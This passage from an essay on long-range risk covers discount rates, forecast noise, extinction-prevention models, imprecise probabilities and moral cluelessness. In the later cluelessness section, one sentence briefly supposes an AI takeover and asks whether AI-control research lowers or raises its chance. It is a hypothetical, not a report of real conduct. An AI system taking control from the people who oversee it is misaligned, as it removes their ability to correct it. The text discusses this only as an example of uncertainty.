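If we treat the two limits as a rough measure of weight, harm in the later period counts about 15% as much as harm in the earlier one. A discount rate of 0.02% a year would reduce the weight to that level in 10,000 years, but the rule doesn't reduce it any further over the remaining 990,000. Governments' ordinary discount rates are all far higher than 0.02%. Even the lowest rate the UK Treasury published, 0.86% after year 300 in its test without pure time preference, would reduce the weight of a dose in year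 10,000 to practically nothing.

### Why rock was easier than people

The assessment could reach so far because the questions were mostly about slow physical processes. Geologists could read the site's past eruptions, earthquakes and wet periods in rocks and sediments going back millions of years, a far longer record than instruments had provided off the coast of Tohoku. Engineers could measure corrosion in a laboratory, though they still had to extrapolate far beyond their measurements. Some predictions also become easier over a longer period. Judging whether nearly all the containers will have failed within a million years is much easier than predicting whether one will fail in year 30,000 or year 60,000.

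The Academy's committee, however, saw no scientific basis for predicting where future people would live, how they would behave or whether they would accidentally drill into the waste. It advised the government to make assumptions about these things instead. The EPA's rule therefore describes a person who lives near the site, has the diet and lifestyle of today's residents of the nearby Amargosa Valley, and drinks two liters of local groundwater a day. The Department of Energy had to account for changes in geology, water flow and climate, but assume that society, technology and human biology would stay as they are now. It also had to assume that someone would eventually drill through a degraded container without noticing.

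The assessment assumes that people in the year 500,000 will live like farmers in present-day Nevada, though nobody involved believed they would. The real inhabitants may have cured cancer or forgotten what radiation is, or there may be none. The assessment can show that if people like us live there, their dose will probably stay below a certain level. This is a weaker claim than a prediction of how many people the waste will harm, but it is enough to compare two designs or reject a bad site.

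The same method would work poorly for a risk that consists mainly of human behavior. An assessment of nuclear war in 2500 that held politics and technology at their present state would ignore most of what could change the risk. The Yucca Mountain case shows that useful analysis of a repository can extend beyond 10,000 years, but it doesn't show how far ahead we can usefully analyze the risk of war.

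### When a cut-off is harmless

A cut-off still has some merit as an administrative convenience. Analysts have limited time, regulators have to compare projects on the same terms, and a licensing hearing could go on for years if either side could introduce any scenario about the distant future. A fixed date largely avoids these problems, and it does little harm if hardly anything important lies beyond it.

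In 2018 the UK Treasury limited its present-value calculations to 125 years, using a schedule that already discounted the future heavily. If the schedule's final rate of 2.5% continued indefinitely, the years after 125 would contribute about 4% of the total value of a project that brings the same benefit every year forever. Most officials could reasonably ignore that, since their estimates of the benefits are seldom accurate to within 4%.

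But the same date would be a bad choice at a lower discount rate. Under the rates that Freeman and Groom propose for social insurance, and assuming the last rate continued, about 37% of the value of the same steady benefit would come after year 125. A planner can check this in a few minutes before adopting a cut-off. The check requires an estimate of how much could be at stake later and how quickly its weight declines, but no forecast of particular events.

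The check also has to allow for harms that arrive late or never end. At Yucca Mountain, stopping at 10,000 years left out the peak radiation dose. The loss from extinction continues for as long as humanity would otherwise have survived, so a total that stops at year 125 may include only a small part of it. Freeman and Groom think discounting is the wrong tool for irreversible outcomes such as extinction, and prefer methods that put a value on keeping options open. For nuclear decommissioning, where costs continue far beyond any standard schedule of discount rates, they recommend a separate welfare analysis instead of a cut-off or an extended discount rate.

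## Predicting what an action will change

The coastal town's planners can put the chance of a great flood in 2126 at 2%, using the base rate. To decide whether to build a sea wall now, they also need to know what difference the wall would make in 2126, which they can't learn from the flood records. By then the wall may have crumbled, or people may have moved uphill. If the planners don't build a wall now, a later council might build one anyway, and the town would be just as safe in 2126.

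Suppose a great flood costs $200 million, an intact wall prevents all the damage, and each year there is a 3% chance that something makes today's wall irrelevant. The wall saves about $4 million on average in its first year. In 2126 it saves only about $200,000 on average because, although the flood is as likely as ever, there is just a 5% chance that the wall still makes a difference.

In *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a proposal on the funding site Manifund, the economist David Bernard distinguishes "state" forecasts, about what the world will be like, from "impact" forecasts, about the difference an action would make. He later wrote on the site that almost all earlier forecasting research was about states. Tetlock's proliferation experts, for example, predicted fairly well which countries would test a nuclear weapon within 25 years, but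 that does not show they could have predicted what a particular treaty or sanction would change.

Without skill, a forecast of an event falls back to the base rate, which may be high enough to act on, but a forecast of an action's effect may fall back to roughly zero, because without evidence the action seems as likely to do harm in a hundred years as to do good. Someone could accept that a disaster is likely, care about it as much as if it were happening tomorrow, and still have no reason to prefer one action to another. This is a much better argument for neglecting the distant future than premises 3 and 4, because it needs neither of them.

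### How a noisy estimate shrinks toward zero

Duncan Webb set out a simple model of this problem in 2021, which Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* explains and applies. An analyst estimates how much good an action will do in each future year. Every estimate is the true benefit plus a random error, and the errors get larger further ahead. Before doing any research, the analyst thinks the action is as likely to be harmful as beneficial, and represents this with a normal distribution centered on zero. Bayes' rule then tells the analyst to multiply each estimate by

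weight = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + noise variance)

The prior variance is the spread of benefits the analyst thought possible before the research, and the noise variance is the spread of the errors. If the prior variance is 1 and the noise variance grows by 0.1 a year, an estimate that an action will save 100 lives a year shrinks like this:

| Years ahead | Noise variance | Weight on the estimate | Lives saved per year, after shrinking |
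|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 50% | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10% | 10 |
| 990 | 99 | 1% | 1 |

The rest of the weight goes to the analyst's prior estimate, which here was zero, so the new estimate shrinks toward zero. For a flood in some distant year, if the planners gave 10% weight to a model that put the chance at 10%, and 90% weight to their base rate of 2%, their estimate would be 2.8%. The same loss of information therefore removes 90% of an action's estimated benefit but leaves the estimated flood risk slightly above the base rate.

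The weight never reaches zero, so distant years still count, but they add up slowly. With the numbers in the table, a benefit that seems to continue unchanged for a million years is worth about as much as 115 years of the same benefit with no uncertainty. If the noise variance grew faster, as 0.1 × t^1.5 after t years, a benefit that seemed to continue forever would be worth only about 11 years of the certain benefit.

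The result depends on first assuming that an action's expected effect is zero. That is reasonable for an action picked at random, but less so for one that has already passed some test. An engineer who knows how concrete ages has good reason to expect a flood wall to stand for decades, and should not start by assuming that it is as likely to cause flooding as to prevent it.

### Evidence from development trials

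Bernard tried to measure how fast the noise grows, using eight randomized trials of programs in poorer countries. The programs included cash transfers in Colombia, Mexico, Uganda and Sri Lanka, psychotherapy in Pakistan and deworming in Kenya. Such trials let researchers observe the effect itself by comparing people who received the program with similar people who did not. The trials followed people for 5 to 20 years.

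The forecasts came from a statistical method called a surrogate index. Researchers use a separate data set to learn how early outcomes relate to later ones, then apply that relationship to a trial's early results. They might predict the effect of deworming on income after ten years using two years of data, then again using six. Comparing errors on the same question corrects for differences in difficulty between questions.

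On average the method underestimated benefits by 0.047 standard deviations. After correcting for this, Rethink Priorities reports that the noise variance grew by about 0.0009 a year, with effects measured in standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.0013 to 0.0031, so the data are compatible with no growth at all. Bernard set the prior variance at 0.054, the variance of the true effects in the trials, and extended the line far beyond the 20 years of data:

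| Assumption about noise | Years until the weight is 10% | Years until the weight is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate, steady growth | 561 | 6,168 |
| Upper end of the confidence interval | 158 | 1,735 |
| No correction for question difficulty | 187 | 2,047 |
| Best estimate, but growth speeds up | 68 | 337 |
| Best estimate, but growth slows down | 13,276 | 484,318 |

The introduction to Bernard's study gives 1,600 and 18,000 years for the best estimate, but those figures would require the noise to grow only a third as fast as Bernard found. The measured growth and the prior variance give 561 and 6,168 years, so those are the figures to use.

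On the best estimate, effects 100 years from now still get almost 40% of full weight, compared with 3% under the UK Treasury's old discount rate. If these trials were a fair guide, uncertainty about effects would be a reason to count the next century somewhat less, but not to ignore it.

Studies that follow up past programs probably make the effects of an action look more predictable than they are. Researchers may be more likely to follow up programs that they expect to have lasting effects. The surrogate index also starts from results observed after the program began, which someone deciding whether to act doesn't have yet. And nobody knows whether findings about the income of Kenyan adults apply to the effects of an arms treaty.

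Bernard calls the assumption that noise keeps growing at a steady rate "heroic", and the last two rows of the table show why. The three growth patterns for the best estimate are hard to tell apart at first, but they put the 10% point anywhere from 68 to 13,276 years ahead. Bernard also keeps the prior variance constant. If it grew as fast as the noise, distant estimates would keep all their weight. One reader objected that the prior variance should shrink, because an action taken today could surely make more difference in ten years than in ten million. The weight would then fall faster than in the table. Twenty years of data aren't enough to tell which of these assumptions is right.

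### Why most effects fade or cancel

Historical evidence covers longer periods. The philosopher David Thorstad uses it in *The scope of longtermism* to argue that an action's long-term benefits rarely outweigh all its short-term effects.

Under *rapid diminution*, the probability of a large long-term effect falls faster than the size of the effect grows. If an action's long-term effects follow a normal distribution around zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance that it saves more than 50 lives is less than one in a million. The chance that it saves a billion is too small to affect the average.

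As evidence, Thorstad cites economists who looked for lasting effects of wartime bombing. They found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least heavily bombed parts of Japan and Vietnam half a century after the bombing. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had returned to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. If destroying a city has so little lasting effect on these measures, we should doubt that a scholarship or a new road will have much.

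Comparisons between regions miss anything that affected a whole country, and Thorstad accepts that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had other lasting effects, since it ended a major war. Some researchers also report effects that lasted for centuries, including that the plough changed how societies divide work between men and women and that the African slave trade lowered trust in the hardest-hit regions. Thorstad points out that other researchers dispute many of these findings and that most of the causes also had enormous effects at the time.

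An effect can last without being predictable. An action's effects *wash out* when the possible good and bad ones are about equally likely and cancel in the average. Thorstad's example is the Roman destruction of Carthage. It clearly shaped the modern world, but even now it is hard to say whether for better or worse, and a Roman senator had far less evidence. He adds that we would have to predict overall value, which is harder than predicting any single quantity. A charity can estimate how many malaria deaths its bed nets will prevent, but whether the nets make a country better off in 200 years also depends on population, economic growth and how its government responds.

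The remaining reason is *option unawareness*. Even if some possible action would predictably do immense good in the far future, it may not be among the actions anyone is considering. Perhaps treating 17 particular children for an eye disease, each on exactly the right day, would greatly improve the course of history, but a donor choosing between half a dozen charities has no way of finding those children.

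Together these points make a good case for judging most ordinary decisions by their nearer effects. But Thorstad is arguing against the view that the far future usually dominates our choices. An action's long-term benefits can be smaller than its short-term ones and still be worth counting, and a harm 30 years away is a long-range risk even though it would come much sooner than the far future longtermists have in mind.

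### Effects a billion years ahead

One of Schwitzgebel's reasons for ignoring effects a billion or more years ahead is that an action's effects may be infinite. Some physical theories imply that the universe will last forever and that almost anything we do will eventually have infinitely many good and bad effects. If there is any chance that this is true, the expected value of every action is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Someone could avoid this problem by ignoring everything after the last stars die, on the grounds that nobody can predict effects so remote. Schwitzgebel replies that if our ignorance justifies that cut-off, it might also justify a much earlier one.

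Schwitzgebel also doubts that anyone can tell which actions would help on that timescale. To show how easy it is to invent a calculation, he supposes that a nuclear war has a 5% chance of wiping out humanity but scares the survivors into being more careful, so that the risk of extinction falls from 2% to 1.9% a century. Humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years would then rise from 13.3% to 14.0%. In another story, humans die out peacefully and leave the Earth to dolphins, whose descendants prove wiser. He recommends neither course, but he thinks both stories are about as well supported as the usual one, in which preventing extinction now leads to a billion good years.

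That comparison seems too harsh over shorter periods, and Schwitzgebel agrees that a nuclear war would plausibly be bad for the next thousand years. There is also no evidence for the tiny improvement in caution, lasting 10,000 years, that the invented benefit depends on, while the deaths in a nuclear war would be certain.

His last argument is that the risk of an action's effects washing out compounds over time. If good effects have a 50% chance of washing out each century, the chance that they last a billion years is less than one in 10 to the power of a million. Even if the chance of washing out were only 1% per million years, the effects would have a 0.004% chance of lasting that long.

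The arithmetic is right if effects wash out at a known, constant rate. But when the rate is uncertain, the lowest plausible rate matters most over long periods, as it does with discount rates. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance that effects almost never wash out, the overall chance of an effect lasting a billion years would be about 0.1%, more than 20 times the 0.004%. Schwitzgebel could answer that we have no grounds for assigning even a one-in-a-thousand chance.

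Schwitzgebel still supports work on climate change and the risks of AI, because some actions taken now might have an overall good or bad effect that lasts a thousand years. He thinks we should ignore effects beyond some point between a thousand and a billion years from now, but he doesn't try to specify that point.

### Preventing a permanent loss

A doctor deciding whether to vaccinate a child against measles only has to know that measles might kill the child soon, that the vaccine works, and that children who survive usually live for decades. The first two are predictions about the near future, and the third is a base rate. Most of the benefit comes in years about which the doctor can't predict anything specific, such as what the child will be doing at 60.

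The same reasoning applies to any *persistent state*, a condition that tends to last once it begins. Extinction is the clearest example. To expect a lasting benefit from preventing it, we need to forecast only as far as the catastrophe and have some reason to think that humanity would last long afterward. We don't need to know who will be alive in the year 5000 or what they will do.

In Webb's model, each additional year makes the estimate noisier. This assumption fits extinction less well than it fits a cash transfer, whose effects mix with everything else that happens to a family. With extinction, much of the uncertainty is about whether the catastrophe happens at all. If it does, the people who would have lived in later centuries never exist, and no later event on Earth is likely to reverse that soon. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* points to lasting states like this one to answer the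 objection that nobody can influence the far future.

Bernard thinks Webb's model still applies, because preventing extinction, like other actions, produces a benefit in every later year. It does, but the errors in those yearly estimates are closely linked, because prevention that works affects every later year in which humanity would otherwise have been extinct.

Thorstad accepts that his three problems do not arise in some cases, such as the search for dangerous asteroids. The Space Guard Survey, a group of projects that the US Congress began funding in the 1990s, has found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometer across, for $70 million. Astronomers can predict orbits a century ahead, people already knew how to carry out the search, and the effects of avoiding extinction could last.

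His estimate of the survey's value needs correcting, though. He assumes that such an asteroid hits the Earth once in 6,000 centuries, that an undetected impact has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, and that 10 trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. He concludes that the survey saves future lives for about $7 each. But multiplying these figures for a single century gives about 1,700 lives saved, or $42,000 each. He seems to have left out the chance of an impact when he calculated the $7.

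Charities can save a life now for several thousand dollars, so on these figures the survey's long-term benefits alone would not make it the better choice. But 10 trillion is the lowest estimate Thorstad cites for the number of future people. With a thousand times as many, the cost per life would be $42. The astronomers' forecasts are the same in both cases, so which choice is better depends on how long humanity would last and how many people would be alive at a time.

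### How long survival would have to last

Tarsney has a model for this question. It gives the long-term value of an action as

value = *p* × ∫ (value per year at time *t*) × e^(−*rt*) d*t*

Here *p* is how much the action raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years, and time *t* starts at the end of that period. The integral adds up the value of each later year, multiplied by the chance that nothing has yet cancelled the difference the action made. Cancelling events happen at rate *r*. One example is a later catastrophe that kills everyone. Another is the arrival of an intelligent species that would have taken humanity's place, because the world would then have had a civilization anyway.

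Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. One is giving vitamin A to children, which would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is work to prevent human extinction, for which he deliberately chooses a low value of *p*. He supposes that if everyone on Earth worked on nothing else for a thousand years, they would raise the chance of survival by only one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labor, so *p* is 2 × 10^−14, or one in 50 trillion.

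If humanity stays on Earth and produces six billion years of healthy life annually, as Tarsney assumes it does now, the formula reduces to roughly 0.00012 ÷ *r* years of healthy life. This exceeds the benefit of the vitamins only if *r* is below about 0.000000012 a year, or one cancelling event in 80 million years, which is an extremely demanding condition.

In Tarsney's other version, people begin settling other star systems a thousand years from now and spread at a tenth of the speed of light. Each star supports 300 million people on average. The number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, so the later years matter much more. As a result, *r* only has to be below about 0.000135, or one event in 7,400 years. The table gives the value of the extinction work as a multiple of the vitamins' value.

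| Cancelling events | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles space |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |

Nobody knows which row is right, or even which column, so Tarsney considers what follows from assigning small probabilities. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity settles space and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance that *r* is as low as one in a million. These two assumptions alone make the extinction work worth at least 47 times as much as the vitamins. But nearly all the value then comes from a scenario with a one-in-a-million probability, before multiplying by *p*, and Tarsney is uneasy about basing decisions on chances that small.

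The case depends much less on remote scenarios if *p* is higher. If *p* is one in ten billion and a future Earth produces 100 times as much value as today's, *r* only has to be below about 0.006 a year, or one cancelling event about every 170 years, even if nobody leaves the solar system.

The estimates of *p* that Tarsney cites for comparison differ by a factor of more than a million. One set of figures for biosecurity spending implies a *p* of at least 6.4 × 10^−14 per million dollars, while a more optimistic figure for reducing extinction risk in general implies 10^−7. This uncertainty is about what a program would achieve against dangers people already worry about, so better information about the distant future would do little to reduce it.

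Finding an asteroid is unlikely to make an impact more probable, but Thorstad suspects that attempts to prevent other catastrophes can backfire. For example, effective altruists put at least $30 million into OpenAI, hoping to make the AI industry more careful. He says they increasingly felt that the company was not a strong advocate for safety, and they lost their places on its board after a dispute in late 2023. He suggests that the money may have helped build a company that will develop dangerous systems. If so, the effect was hard to predict even a few years ahead, and the mistake would be worse if it led to extinction, which is permanent.

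Thorstad also presents a dilemma about survival. If the risk of extinction is high, preventing one catastrophe achieves little, because another will soon follow. If the risk is low, there is little to prevent. A calculation supports him. Suppose the yearly risk never changes and we could remove all of it for the next hundred years. Humanity would then survive exactly 100 years longer on average, whether the yearly risk was 1% or 0.001%, because people at the end of the century would face the same prospects as people today.

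The dilemma is weaker if the risk is high now and falls later. With a 10% risk this century and a risk of 0.001% a year afterward, removing this century's risk would add about 10,000 years on average. Some writers expect the risk to fall, for example once people live on many planets. Tarsney calls this plausible but speculative. Settling space would protect people from asteroids, but perhaps not from engineered diseases or war. Also, most of the risks people worry about today were unimaginable a century ago.

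So the argument from persistence depends on a judgment about extinction risk in later centuries, and nobody has a record of forecasting that. The judgment doesn't have to be precise, and an extra century for billions of people would be an enormous benefit even if the risk never fell. Tarsney's comparison also leaves out every benefit in the next thousand years, so a program that failed his test could still be an excellent way to protect people in 2060.

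Survival also has to be good for the argument to work. Tarsney considers whether civilizations might drift between good and terrible conditions, so that the average value of keeping one going is close to zero. He doubts it, because the good and the bad would have to balance almost exactly, but he thinks it deserves more study. Someone who expects the future to be bad on balance would reach the opposite conclusion about preventing extinction, however well they could predict its effects.

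### Institutions and values

Most attempts to improve the future have less permanent aims than preventing extinction. Suppose a country adopts a constitutional right that has a 1% chance of repeal each year. Without the campaign for it, there would have been a 2% chance each year that someone else secured the same right. Either event would end the campaign's effect, and the chance of one or the other is about 3% a year. The campaign therefore makes a difference for about 33 years on average, though the right would last about a century.

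Tarsney's model also covers such reforms, with a higher value of *r*. A difference lasts only if the new state and the one it replaces are both persistent. Extinction probably meets this condition, since Tarsney thinks it safe to assume that replacements for human civilization appear no more than once in a million years. An election law usually doesn't, because a later government can repeal it or would have passed something similar anyway. He concludes that work to prevent extinction may do more expected good in the far future than efforts to reform institutions or change values.

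MacAskill argues that some changes other than extinction could last just as long. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published by the research organization Forethought, he sets out three conditions: history could easily have gone another way, the effect lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, and we can predict whether it makes the future better or worse.

Past changes seldom seem to meet all three conditions. If the plough shaped relations between men and women for thousands of years, it met the second. But the farmers who adopted it were presumably thinking about their fields, and it is hard to see how they could have predicted that effect. People who write a constitution know much better what they are trying to change, but they can't count on it lasting.

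MacAskill expects new technology to make lasting control easier. In a summary of Forethought's research, he gives the example of star systems that are much easier to defend than to attack. Whoever received them first could in principle keep them indefinitely, so an early agreement on how to divide them would matter for as long as civilization lasts. He thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress in AI, will begin within ten years, and that it could soon bring many new ways to make arrangements permanent.

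If he is right, decisions about institutions in the next few decades could be as hard to reverse as extinction. But acting on his argument takes more foresight than surveying asteroids. Astronomers can check orbits and geologists can count craters, but nobody has seen a war between star systems or a political arrangement that lasted a million years. People would have to predict which technologies will arrive, whether those technologies will favor defense, and which starting arrangement would turn out best for people very different from themselves. If they are wrong about the arrangement, they could make a bad one permanent.

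## Deciding when probabilities are vague or tiny

An estimate that weighed several reference classes put the chance of nuclear use in the next century between 10% and 31%. For many other risks the range is much wider, and nobody can defend one number within it. The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), used "risk" for chances that people can measure, such as the share of houses that burn down in a year, and "uncertainty" for those they can't. Keynes drew a similar distinction in 1937. He considered life expectancy only slightly uncertain and the weather moderately so. But for a European war, or the price of copper in 20 years, he saw "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever".

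That is close to premise 3, but Keynes did not go on to premise 4. He added that people have to act anyway and usually rely on conventions, such as assuming the present is a good guide to the future. Decision theorists have since developed more explicit rules for acting without a single probability.

### Rules for a range of probabilities

An *imprecise probability* is the set of probabilities consistent with the evidence. Suppose protection costs 1 and removes a possible loss of 1,000, and the evidence shows only that the chance of the loss is between 0.01% and 1%. The expected loss without protection is then between 0.1 and 10. Protection is worth its cost if the chance is above 0.1%, but the range extends both above and below that figure.

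One rule, called maxmin, is to choose the option whose worst expected result is best. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989) derives this rule from assumptions about a person's preferences, including an aversion to uncertainty. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 10 at worst, while protection costs 1 whatever the probability, so the rule favors protection.

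A more permissive rule forbids an option only if some other option does better on every probability in the set. Mogensen (2019) calls this the *maximality rule* in *Maximal cluelessness*. It permits either choice here, because protection is better if the probability is above 0.1% and doing nothing is better if it is below.

A third kind of rule puts some weight on the worst end of the range and the rest on the best end. With a weight of *w* on the worst end, the expected loss is 10*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*), which exceeds 1 if *w* is more than 1/11. So someone who gives the worst end even a tenth of the weight should buy protection.

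The next table changes the cost of protection and adds dismissal for comparison.

| Cost of protection | Maxmin | Maximality | Half the weight on each end | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Protect | Protect | Protect | Do nothing |
| 1 | Protect | Either | Protect | Do nothing |
| 7 | Protect | Either | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 20 | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |

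None of the three rules treats the chance of the loss as zero. Under all three, protection is worth buying at a cost of 0.05, because the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every probability in the set. The rules differ only when protection costs between 0.1 and 10, where the evidence doesn't show whether it is worth the cost.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* treats the two main rules as separate standards of rationality. It calls a choice "objectively rational" if it does at least as well as the alternative on every probability in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its worst expected result is at least as good. At a cost of 1, buying protection is subjectively but not objectively rational. A cautious planner has good reason to buy it but could not show a skeptic that refusing is a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for something similar to objective rationality when they demand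 that governments justify burdensome restrictions to people who doubt the forecasts.

The maxmin rule fits a common reaction to missing information. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and many of them would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability fits both choices, because the first makes sense only if you expect fewer than 30 black balls and the second only if you expect more than 30. Maxmin explains both choices because it compares the worst cases. Red has a known one-in-three chance, while black might have none. "Black or yellow" has a known two-in-three chance, while "red or yellow" might have only one in three.

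Mogensen objects that maxmin makes people act as if the worst estimate were correct, and that rationality surely doesn't require so much pessimism. Maxmin also gives great power to whoever sets the top of the range. If one alarmed adviser persuades the planner to include 10%, then under maxmin the planner should be willing to pay 100 instead of 10.

Maximality has the opposite fault of permitting too much. Suppose a half-height barrier costs 0.6 and halves the loss. It beats doing nothing if the chance of the loss is above 0.12%, and it beats full protection if the chance is below 0.08%. Maximality permits it because neither alternative beats it across the whole range. Yet at every probability, at least one of them is better. Mogensen considers a stricter rule that would exclude the half-height barrier, but that rule would also exclude the popular choices in Ellsberg's problem. He thinks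 every known rule has drawbacks and claims only that maximality is too plausible to reject.

### The argument for a single number

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational people never have imprecise probabilities. Suppose someone puts the chance of rain between 10% and 80% and knows that two bets are coming. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Bet A is worth between −$5 and $12.50 on average, and Bet B between −$7.50 and $10, so maximality permits refusing each of them. But taking both wins $5 whatever the weather, so Elga thinks no rational person would refuse both.

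The simplest reply is that people don't have to judge each bet in isolation. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that someone with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and that Elga's assumptions are too strong. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also concludes that Elga has not proved that probabilities must be sharp. Mogensen adds that a person who follows maxmin and thinks ahead will take both bets. If they refused Bet A, they would refuse Bet B too and win nothing. If they accept Bet A, they could still lose money, so they will also accept Bet B to guarantee the $5. Elga's *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* lists the treatment of a similar rule among the original paper's errors.

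The replies show that imprecise probabilities can be rational, but only if we give up the idea that a series of reasonable choices is always reasonable as a whole. People who want to ignore long-range risks should hope the replies succeed, because if Elga is right, every rational person has a definite probability for every event, however poor the evidence, and premise 3 is false. Elga's argument doesn't determine what that probability should be. In the protection example, a prior that treats each factor of ten as equally likely gives an average chance of 0.21%, so protection would be worth buying at any cost up to about 2.1.

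### Cluelessness

In all these examples, protection has a known effect. Suppose instead that the barrier might cause the same loss of 1,000, for example by trapping water behind it, and that the chance of this is between zero and 2%. The worst expected loss with the barrier is now 21, compared with 10 without it, so maxmin rules out the barrier. Maximality still permits either choice. A large enough side effect with a vague enough probability can outweigh everything else people know about an action.

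Some philosophers think nearly all actions are like this. Mogensen retells a story that Johann Kühberger, later a priest in Passau, saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube when both were boys. Even trivial actions can have enormous effects, because delaying someone by a few seconds can change which child they conceive, and that child will affect others. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that the effects we can foresee are therefore "a drop in the ocean", as MIT's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* puts it. If so, anyone who judges actions by their consequences has little idea which actions are right, a predicament called *cluelessness*.

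In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves accepts much of this. The unforeseen effects of helping an old woman across the road don't fade over time or cancel out. If an action has 10,000 independent effects that are each as likely to be good as bad, the net effect will typically be about 100 times the size of one of them and is very unlikely to be near zero.

But Greaves points out that people can still compare *expected* effects. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. The two stories deserve equal probability, so they drop out of the comparison, and the foreseeable benefit decides. This relies on a limited form of the principle of indifference, which Greaves defends for such symmetrical cases despite its general problems. The difficulty remains in what Greaves calls *complex* cases,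 where people have definite reasons to expect one action to have better indirect effects, different reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. (*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* contends that the line between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem worse.)

The standard complex case is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out bed nets. Saving children's lives may increase the population, or reduce it if parents respond by having fewer children. A larger population may damage the environment or produce more inventions. Mogensen compares this charity with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children at an average cost of about $7,500. He cites estimates that the malaria charity can save a young child's life for about $4,500. But a tiny change in the chance of human extinction could matter more than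 either benefit, and nobody knows which donation would change it for the better. Mogensen concludes that someone who cares only about the total good, has suitably imprecise probabilities and follows maximality does not have to prefer the bed nets.

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a small calculation. The nets are worth 10 to a child and the wish is worth 1. People in the future lose 100 if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The chance that resources run out is 30% if the donor grants the wish, but anywhere from 30% to 80% if the donor buys nets. The expected value of the wish is then 6, and the expected value of the nets is between −60 and 15. The nets' tenfold advantage in the effects we understand has almost no influence on the result.

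DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, gives another reason for such wide ranges. People can describe many possible futures only in rough outline, and there are others that nobody has thought of. We know too little about the unimagined ones to say how much probability or value to give them. Discovering a new possibility should also change our view of the rest, but it is unclear how. For example, research on controlling AI systems might lower the chance of an AI takeover, or raise it by making companies complacent. DiGiovanni uses an invented range for this effect, from two percentage points lower to one point higher, and defends it by arguing that nobody has reason to choose a narrower one.

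### Does cluelessness permit neglect?

In a 2026 summary that is also called *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni concludes that concern for the total good of everyone who will ever live cannot justify preferring any action to any other. The argument applies equally to bed nets, asteroid surveys and the choice to ignore the distant future, since all of them have unknown long-term effects. It therefore gives no reason to favor helping people now over protecting the distant future. Mogensen also expects that we cannot say whether long-term projects are better than the alternatives, but he does not find near-term projects any easier to judge.

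Getting from cluelessness to neglect takes a further step, and Kollin and colleagues propose one called *bracketing*, which means setting aside the people for whom we can't tell which option is better and deciding on behalf of the rest. In the donation example, this removes future people from the comparison and leaves 10 against 1 in favor of the nets. They think bracketing generally favors helping people in the near term.

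Bracketing has a drawback when there are three options. Suppose options A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 1 to people alive today. To future people, A is worth 0, B is worth something between −5 and 15, and C is worth 10.

| Comparison | Which is better for future people? | Verdict after bracketing |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | Unclear, so set them aside | A, by 3 to 2 |
| B or C | Unclear, so set them aside | B, by 2 to 1 |
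| C or A | C | C, by 11 to 3 |

Kollin and colleagues acknowledge that bracketing can rank options in a circle, so that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Someone who paid a small fee for each improvement could end up with the original option and less money. But they show that a version of bracketing for sequences of choices avoids this kind of loss. They also distinguish two forms of the theory and reject the simpler one, because it can recommend an option that turns out worse whatever happens. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* defends the simpler form.

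Even if bracketing is right, it does not exclude every effect beyond a certain date, because, as Kollin and colleagues note, people can be more clueless about an earlier effect than a later one. The coastal town's planners know fairly well that a sound sea wall would protect residents from drowning in 2060, so bracketing would keep those residents in the calculation. It would probably leave out the wall's effect on the chance of extinction in the year 50,000. The result is much closer to Schwitzgebel's position than to a ban on thinking more than ten years ahead.

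DiGiovanni also limits the argument to very far-reaching goals. For more local goals, people often understand how their actions work and have evidence of past success, and rules such as honesty don't depend on adding up all consequences. A town council whose job is to protect its residents for the next 80 years is therefore not clueless in this sense, although a philanthropist who wants to improve the whole future might be.

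Critics think even the philanthropist has some guidance. *Clues for consequentialists* argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if nobody can trace the effects of a single act. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* similarly suggests that actions with good visible effects are more likely than not to be good in the long run. The paper accepts that it can be extremely hard to tell what is best, but distinguishes this from the much stronger claim that nobody could ever form a reasonable judgment. The main counterexample to that claim is nuclear war, because we should doubt any theory that implies starting one is no worse in expectation than not starting one.

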